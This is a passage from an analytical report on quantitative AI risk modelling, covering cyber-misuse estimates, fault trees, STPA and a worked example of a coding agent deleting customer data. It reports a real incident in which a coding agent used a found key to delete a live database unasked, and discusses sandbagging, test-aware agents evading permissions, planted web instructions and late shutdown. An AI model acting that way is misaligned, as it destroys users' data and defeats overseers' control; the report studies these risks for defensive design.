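Other researchers have made narrower estimates or avoided exact ones. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) laid the groundwork for the cyber models. It used the same kind of expert elicitation to link one benchmark, Cybench, to one factor. The result gives an analyst one branch of a risk tree but no estimate of harm.

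Righetti (2025), in *Dual-use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates how an experimental result would change the risk of a catastrophe. As Murray and colleagues describe the approach, an analyst might suppose that AI raised the share of science undergraduates able to make a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, then estimate how much more likely this made an epidemic started by a lone terrorist. Halstead and Righetti (2025) apply similar reasoning to computer worms. These estimates are conditional, so they are useful only once somebody has run the experiment.

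Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, work with costs instead of probabilities. They draw on more than 12,000 real cases of attempted AI use in cyberattacks. They call a step a bottleneck if it takes at least 10% of an attack's resources, then measure how much AI reduces its cost. A cost can be easier to measure than a probability, but to get from a lower cost to a number of victims, an analyst would still have to estimate how many more attacks people would make.

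Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) avoid exact probabilities in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. Assessors look for hazards by going through a system's capabilities, its knowledge, what it has access to and the areas of society it could affect. They then place each harm in a band of likelihood and a band of severity. For likelihood, the suggested formula is

P(harm) = P(the capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm occurs, if someone misuses it)

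Each factor is conditional on the one before, so the formula doesn't assume independence. The bands show that the estimates are rough but don't reduce their uncertainty. If an assessor knows each of the three factors only to within a tenfold band, the product could lie anywhere in a thousandfold range.

Before the workshop paper, Jackson published another proposal, which uses a Bayesian network to decide whether an AI-enabled cyber threat has crossed a threshold that could trigger a pause in deployment or a compulsory audit. The network has separate entries for defences and attackers' abilities. The nine SaferAI models instead assume a fixed level of defence for each kind of target, and they leave out new defences that companies might adopt in response to AI-assisted attacks. Jackson and colleagues list the main weaknesses of the network approach. A standard network can't represent feedback,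 such as defenders responding to a new kind of attack, and the number of probabilities it needs grows very quickly. An event with five yes-or-no causes needs 32 conditional probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024. Experts would have to supply most of them.

### Factors that rise together

The workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' paper identified independence between model parameters as an open problem. Jackson and colleagues report that most current models assume this independence, and that the assumption is "rarely justified". Several co-authors, including Murray and Wisakanto, built the models they are criticising.

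AI abilities tend to improve together. A model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it from security software. If an expert has underestimated how much AI helps with one step, their estimates for the other steps are probably also too low.

The ransomware results show how much correlation between the inputs could matter. In the left-hand column, the 95th percentile is about 16 times the 5th for the number of groups, 8 times for attempts, 34 times for the probability of success and 7 times for recovery costs. If the four uncertainties are independent and roughly symmetric on a logarithmic scale, the combined ratio is about 200, which matches the simulation. If all four rose and fell together, it would be about 29,000. The true ratio is presumably somewhere in between.

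Dependence can also raise the expected damage. Suppose there are equally likely to be 5 or 15 groups, and the probability of success is equally likely to be 3% or 9%. If the two are independent, the expected product is 10 × 0.06 = 0.6. If the higher values always occur together, it is

(5 × 0.03 + 15 × 0.09) ÷ 2 = 0.75

or a quarter more. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves out this particular link, although more criminals would probably attempt an attack that usually works.

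The risk models by Murray and colleagues allow for some dependence between factors. The experts estimate every factor for an AI system of a stated ability, and each simulation draw uses one expert's answers throughout. But this can't correct for a benchmark score that is too low. If testers fail to bring out everything an AI system can do, or the system deliberately underperforms, every factor in all nine scenarios will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that an explicit estimate of this possibility would outweigh every other parameter.

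Adding dependence to a model is difficult, though, because each pair of parameters could need its own correlation, and five parameters form 10 pairs while ten form 45. Jackson and colleagues warn that the uncertainty in these extra correlations can defeat the purpose of including them. An alternative that needs no new data is to run the model twice, once with independent factors and once with all of them moving together, and report both ranges.

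The trees leave out routes to harm as well as correlations. Ordinary Bayesian networks often include a "leak" term, a small probability that the event happens for a reason nobody has modelled. Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity. A nonzero leak term would serve the same purpose as the allowance for unknown crash patterns in Salay and colleagues' model of missed vehicles.

### Few outcomes to check against

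The comparison with real ransom payments covers only the scenario without AI. Murray and colleagues haven't tested the estimated effect of AI against real events. In their other checks, they test for consistency, such as whether simulated and human experts agree, but they note that two methods can agree and both be wrong.

Ransomware is common enough that some of Murray and colleagues' predictions should be testable. They say that one of their models predicts a rise in attacks per group, once AI can solve all of BountyBench, that is large enough for security companies to notice. The human experts' estimates may support this, but the simulated specialists' most common value rises only from 215 attempts a year to 250. Failed attacks are so poorly recorded that nobody would notice a change that small. Murray and colleagues also plan to publish predictions before experiments that compare attackers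 with and without AI help, which would be a fairer test.

Many real attacks are on record, but the records are of limited help in measuring AI's effect. Public databases of software flaws usually don't record whether AI helped anyone find or exploit them. As criminals build AI into their routine work, recent attacks made without it will also become harder to find, and a comparison with older attacks would mix the effect of AI with the effects of every other change since then.

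For biological attacks and loss of control over AI systems, there is almost nothing to compare a risk model's estimates with. Some workshop participants favoured building several models and comparing or averaging their results, as weather forecasters do. Forecasters can give more weight to models that predicted past weather well, but AI risk models have no such record. Models that rely on the same benchmarks and the same few experts could also agree because they share mistakes.

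Priorities may be easier to agree on than the amount of damage. Two models might give yearly damage estimates of $100 million and $1 billion, yet both show that better backups would reduce the damage more than staff training. That would be enough for a security team with a limited budget, but not for a regulator who has to decide whether the total risk is tolerable, especially since the chosen scenarios cover only part of the danger and so tend to give a lower bound.

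None of these works is a tree for a particular deployment, such as a hospital's summarising tool, a household robot or a factory control system. Such a tree could be easier to check. For example, if the hospital's tool put a wrong dose in two letters a week and the checking doctor overlooked one error in ten, the tree would predict about ten wrong doses reaching patients each year. One year of records would be enough to reveal an error of a factor of three in that estimate.

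### The case for doing without probabilities

Many AI developers use a simpler approach that avoids a chain of uncertain estimates. If a test shows that a model has a certain dangerous ability, the developer applies safeguards it chose in advance. The ransomware model starts from the same kind of test result and adds expert opinion about criminals, victims and costs. When those opinions differ by a factor of 200, a developer could reasonably prefer to act on the test alone.

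Some harms may also be so serious that people don't want to weigh their probability at all. Jackson and colleagues cite the treaties that ban chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines instead of managing their risk. Supporters of "red lines" for AI want similar bans. Probability estimates are least reliable for unprecedented catastrophes, where a ban is most attractive.

Murray and colleagues object that an ability threshold doesn't show how much the safeguards reduce the risk, or whether they are sufficient. A threshold can also be vague. Two companies could promise to act if a model gave "meaningful uplift" to someone making a biological weapon and mean very different things by it. According to Jackson and colleagues' summary, California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could plausibly contribute to an event with more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage.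 This definition gives the size of the event but leaves its probability open, because "plausibly" could mean one chance in ten or one in a million.

Written safety cases, which set out an argument and evidence that a system is safe, are another alternative. They can include considerations that don't fit into a tree. But if the argument has ten parts that all have to be true, and the author is independently 99% sure of each, the conclusion is only about 90% certain. A safety case that leaves out the percentages has the same problem, but it is harder to see.

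The strongest argument for publishing numbers is that they make mistakes easier to find. A reader who disagrees with the $102 million can trace the disagreement to the number of attempts per group and recalculate the result. Nobody could do that with the claim that AI "significantly" increases ransomware risk. But people may quote the $102 million without its assumptions, or the $103 million without its range.

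Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, compare techniques from five safety-critical fields, including fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks. They recommend combining firm guarantees against events that society considers unacceptable with probabilities for everything else. This is sensible in principle, but guarantees against misuse are hard to obtain. The cyber models assume that determined attackers can get around a model's safeguards or modify an openly published one. If that is right, a developer could probably rule out misuse of a dangerous ability only by not releasing the model.

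## Ways to place a general-purpose model in a tree

The published cybercrime models cover whole populations of attackers. An engineer deploying one coding agent has a smaller problem, but still has to decide what to enter in the tree for that agent.

This section uses an invented example throughout. A company's coding agent carries out 20,000 tasks a year, and the top event is the permanent loss of customer data. This happens only if the agent issues a destructive command (such as deleting a database), the permissions let it through, and the backups fail. The permissions fail 1 time in 100 and the backups 1 time in 1,000.

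| Assumption about the agent | Calculation | Losses per year |
|---|---|---|
| Issues the command in 1 task in 1,000 | 20,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.001 | 0.0002 |
| Issues the command in every task | 20,000 × 1 × 0.01 × 0.001 | 0.2 |
| Issues it in 1 task in 1,000 and can reach the backups, which then fail too | 20,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 × 1 | 0.2 |

The first result is one loss every 5,000 years, and the other two are one every five years. The two cases with equal results need different fixes. If the agent always issues the command, only the permissions and backups prevent a loss, so strengthening either one helps. If the agent can reach the backups, they add no protection, and buying more of the same kind would waste money. Moving them out of the agent's reach brings the rate back to 0.0002 losses a year. If the agent always issued the command and could also reach the backups, the company would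 lose data 200 times a year.

An incident in April 2026 was close to the case with reachable backups. Abdelwahab describes it in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for Railway, the company that hosted the database. A customer's coding agent found an access key on the user's machine and used it to delete a live database. Nobody had asked for the deletion, which the agent treated as a step towards fixing an unrelated problem. The key gave access to everything in the customer's account, far more than the work required. The deletion took effect at once, whereas deletions made through Railway's dashboard could be undone for 48 hours.

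According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, the customer's founder said the backups were on the same volume as the live data, so one command wiped both. Railway says the backups only looked unavailable. It later recovered the data and has since added the 48-hour delay to the route the agent used.

### A measured rate for one deployment

A company can measure the agent's rate if it uses the agent for one kind of work and can detect the event automatically. Destructive commands suit this well because ordinary software can log each one, including those that the permissions block. If the agent issued a destructive command in 1 task in 1,000, the company would see about 20 a year. A count of 20 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 12 to 31 for the expected yearly number, which is precise enough for most decisions.

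If the company changed the model every month, it would see fewer than two destructive commands per version, too few to notice that a new version was twice as bad. It would also have to rerun stored tasks after each update.

The barriers need evidence too, and it may be harder to get. Suppose the company tests its backups by restoring them once a week, and all 52 tests in a year succeed. The formula that BMW uses for its sensors then gives a failure probability of 1 in 54. Using that instead of 1 in 1,000 raises the expected losses from 0.0002 to 0.0037 a year. Supporting the original figure with 95% confidence would take about 58 years of weekly tests. If the agent has been measured well, the backups could easily be the least certain part of the tree.

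### An interval carried through the tree

A company that has no log yet can enter a range. If its engineers think the agent issues a destructive command in between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 tasks, the expected number of losses is between 0.00002 and 0.002 a year. The company can go ahead without narrowing the range if it tolerates one loss a century (0.01 a year), but it needs more data first if it tolerates only one in 1,000 years (0.001 a year).

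Werling and colleagues treat sensor failures in a similar way. They distinguish chance in events, such as whether a pedestrian steps out, from uncertainty that more data would reduce, such as doubt about a sensor's true failure probability. For a sensor that missed nothing in 1,000 encounters, the most plausible failure probability is zero, and higher values quickly become less plausible. They use this whole plausibility curve when calculating the failure probability of the three-sensor vote.

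Ranges widen quickly when several factors are uncertain. Suppose the permissions fail between 1 time in 1,000 and 1 in 10, and the backups between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. Multiplying all the low ends and then all the high ends gives a range of 0.0000002 to 0.2 losses a year. If the uncertainties are independent, the factors are unlikely to all be at the same extreme. Treating each range as a 95% interval that is symmetric on a logarithmic scale then gives a combined interval of about 0.000004 to 0.011. The average is 0.0016, eight times the product of the three middle values, because the high values pull it up.

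An interval is useful only if its upper end is credible. An upper end of 1 task in 100 may be reasonable for an agent that works on the company's own files. If the agent also reads web pages, someone could plant instructions in them telling it to delete the database, and there would be little basis for any upper end below a probability of 1.

### Assuming certain failure

Entering a probability of 1 removes the need for any evidence about the model. BMW's engineers screen short-lived scenarios this way, and accept a hazard only if the resulting injury rate is a small fraction of the target for the whole system. Otherwise they change the product to make the scenario rarer or less harmful, or write a safety requirement for it. They don't allow this shortcut for continuous tasks such as following a truck, which take up too much driving time.

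Assuming the worst on all 20,000 tasks is rather like applying the shortcut to following a truck, and most companies would find 0.2 losses a year intolerable. But the company can also change the product. If only 100 tasks a year need access to the customer database, and the agent has no key to it the rest of the time, the expected losses are

100 × 1 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.001 per year

even if the agent issues the command every time it has access. This works only if the agent can't find a key elsewhere, as the one on Railway did. If the company wanted the same result with access on every task, the permissions and backups together could fail no more than once in 20 million tasks. At present they fail once in 100,000.

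Because of this assumption, the company also has to ask what "1 time in 100" means. The permissions might let through one attempt in 100, or there might be a 1 in 100 chance that the company set them up wrongly and they let every attempt through. Both give 0.2 expected losses a year. In the first case, the company has about an 18% chance of losing data in a given year. In the second, it is almost certainly safe, but there is a 1% chance that losses start within weeks.

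Medical software shows a drawback of assuming certain failure. The 2006 edition of IEC 62304, a medical software standard, said there was no agreement on how to estimate the probability of software failures, and required manufacturers to assume 100%. The Johner Institute calls this requirement highly problematic, and the 2015 edition dropped it. One problem is that the calculated risk is no lower for better software. A company choosing between an agent that issues a destructive command in 1 task in 100 and one that does so in 1 in 10,000 would calculate 0.2 losses a year for both.

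### Separate trees for tested and untested behaviour

An analyst can also build two trees, one for a model that behaves as it did in testing and one for a model that doesn't. This suits an agent that has a good test record but may have recognised the tests. In the example, the first tree uses the measured rate of 1 in 1,000, and the second assumes that the agent always issues the command. If the company puts the chance of the second case at 1%, the expected losses are

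0.99 × 0.0002 + 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.0022 per year

The second tree contributes about nine-tenths of this. Even if its chance were only 1 in 1,000, it would contribute as much as the first. Measuring the agent's ordinary error rate more precisely therefore helps little unless the company is more than 99.9% sure that the tests were valid. METR's reviewers did not find evidence nearly that strong in Anthropic's risk report.

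Reporting the two results separately is better than adding them up, because no company would experience the combined rate of 0.0022. The rate is 0.0002 if the model behaves as tested and 0.2 if it doesn't. If 1,000 companies used the same model in the same way, together they would lose data about once in five years in the first case and 200 times a year in the second. An insurer that covered them all could go bankrupt by planning for the average of 2.2 losses a year.

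The barriers in the second tree need their own failure probabilities. An agent that deletes data by accident won't look for a way around the permissions, but one that behaves differently than it did in tests might. If such an agent got past the permissions half the time and could reach the backups, the second tree would give 10,000 losses a year. That figure isn't a literal prediction, but it shows that the design depends almost entirely on the model behaving well.

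### A tree without numbers

Even if nobody trusts the estimated failure rates, the diagram can show an engineer that a design has lost a barrier. In the original design, the minimal cut set has three events: the destructive command, a permissions failure and a backup failure. If the agent can reach the backups, the set shrinks to two events.

Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, recommend fault trees as one qualitative method in a catalogue of more than 100 strategies from fields such as nuclear engineering and medicine. They consider full probabilistic analysis impractical for systems built on language models, because attackers adapt and nobody can list all the possible outcomes. Many of the strategies are general precautions, such as safety margins and designs that fail safe. In an earlier project to reduce invented answers from a system with its own knowledge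 base, 15% of the strategies looked highly promising and were new to the project, and the developers had already considered or used another 31%. Gutfraind and Bier consider the approach best for new applications, and expect analysts to move towards probabilities as data accumulate.

A diagram can't show whether three barriers are enough, because it looks the same whether the three events each happen once in ten attempts or once in 10,000.

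### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

Analysts who draw a fault tree tend to think of parts that break. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a way of finding other routes to harm. It treats accidents as failures of control, which can occur even when every part works as designed. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, sets out its four stages:

1. The analysts list the losses they want to prevent, and the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to those losses.
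2. They draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands to whom and what feedback comes back.
3. They ask how each command could be unsafe. It might be missing when needed, or given in the wrong circumstances. It might come too early, too late or out of order, or it might stop too soon or go on too long.
4. They work out why someone might give an unsafe command, or why a safe one might not take effect.

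In the invented company, deleting an old database is a legitimate command when the agent is moving the data to a new one, but it is unsafe before the copying has finished. The permissions would allow the command even then, because the agent is supposed to delete that database eventually. A tree that began with "agent issues a forbidden command" would miss this case, but the question about timing reveals it.

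*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to a coding agent inside a generic AI company reconstructed from public documents. The controllers are an oversight team, a software engineer and the agent, and they ultimately control the company's code. The analysis found eight hazards. One is that the agent has permissions its task doesn't require, and another is that the company has deployed it in a way that prevents a safe rollback or shutdown. The Railway incident illustrates the first and, since the deletion couldn't be undone, arguably the second.

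The analysts invert each hazard to get a requirement. For excess permissions, the company must give the agent only the permissions its current task needs, and must detect and withdraw any extra permissions before the agent uses them. If the agent has already used them, the company must reverse the resulting changes, including any accounts the agent created.

One of the unsafe commands is a shutdown that comes too late. The oversight team might see the problem but have to wait for approval, or the warning might sit in a queue. In the company that Carlucci and colleagues describe, a case reaches a human reviewer about 30 minutes after the agent's session ends. TechSpot reports that the deletion on Railway took 9 seconds. A shutdown command that works every time it is used could still come too late to stop a deletion that fast.

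Carlucci and colleagues set fault trees aside because they think these trees trace harm to the failure of individual parts and assume a clear triggering event. But people might lose control of an AI system gradually. They use a second method, which examines how ordinary work varies, to describe how exceptions to permissions pile up while the company removes alerts that have never caught anything. Each of these changes is reasonable, but they all weaken control.

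This argument applies more to how analysts usually choose events than to fault trees themselves. "Shutdown comes too late" can be a basic event once somebody has thought of it, and nuclear engineers have already put unsafe commands identified with STPA into fault trees. Gradual weakening is harder to represent, but an analyst can recalculate the tree with weaker barriers. If the permissions in the example failed 1 time in 10 and the backups 1 time in 100, the expected losses would rise a hundredfold, to 0.02 a year.

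There is some evidence that STPA is worth the effort. Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in a service. Finding them at the design stage would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Another careful method might also have found them, and Mylius does not claim that STPA is unique in this respect.

The results also depend on who does the analysis. Carlucci and colleagues accept that other analysts would probably draw a different control structure and find different hazards. Mylius responds to concerns about subjectivity by arguing that expert judgement may be the best option when data are scarce and the possible harm is severe. That is a fair reason to avoid false precision, but two experts could still reach different results.

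### From hazards to enforced rules

STPA can also produce rules that ordinary software enforces. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a calendar agent that moves a work meeting to make room for a medical appointment, then emails coworkers and reveals what the appointment is for. No tool malfunctions, and the harm comes from passing information from the calendar to the email.

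The analysis leads to two rules. An email must not contain details that should be kept private from its recipient, and the agent must email every attendee after each change to an event. More generally, a rule can forbid an action, require it, allow it without asking the user, or allow it only after the user confirms. Software outside the model checks each action before it happens, so the agent can't simply ignore the rules.

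Doshi and colleagues tested this on a formal model of the system. Without the rules, the checking program quickly found a sequence of steps that leaked private data, but with them it found none among all sequences up to a set length. They had not yet built the enforcement software, and the guarantee holds only if the labels that mark information as private are correct. They also limit the approach to agents with narrow jobs, because they think a general-purpose agent does too many things for its safety requirements to be stated precisely.

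The coding agent's company could use such a rule to make a person confirm every deletion of customer data. The rule would become part of the permissions in the tree. The company would still need to estimate how often someone labels customer data wrongly or confirms a deletion without reading the request.

### Why decisions still need likelihoods

STPA gives the company a list of possible repairs but no order in which to make them. Carlucci and colleagues decline to rank their hazards because likelihoods based on public documents would seem more precise than they are. They leave the ranking to developers, who have their own incident records. Mylius suggests starting with the losses that matter most to the people affected, which accounts for severity but not for how often each loss might happen.

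Touzet and colleagues object that scenarios can't support real trade-offs without estimates, though they also think estimates alone give an incomplete picture. Even Khlaaf, who opposes fault trees for AI, defines risk by the probability and severity of a hazard. In one example, Khlaaf puts biased output from a language model in a likelihood band between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10.

Rough estimates are often enough. Werling and colleagues find that approximate numbers tend to lead to more consistent decisions than purely qualitative analysis. Their example is IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, which sorts tolerable failure rates into levels that differ by powers of ten. The level determines how rigorous the development process must be, so the number is useful even if nobody can measure whether the finished software achieves it.

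Suppose the company's agent can reach the backups, which gives 0.2 losses a year, and the company can afford only one repair.

| Repair | Losses per year |
|---|---|
| Halve the agent's rate of destructive commands | 0.1 |
| Make the permissions ten times as reliable | 0.02 |
| Move the backups out of the agent's reach | 0.0002 |

Moving the backups is the best repair unless they would then fail more than 1 time in 10, which is 100 times the assumed rate. The rate at which the agent issues destructive commands doesn't affect this ranking, because it multiplies all three results equally, so a company can choose the best repair without knowing it. To decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable, the company needs either an estimate of that rate or barriers that would keep the risk tolerable even if the agent always failed.
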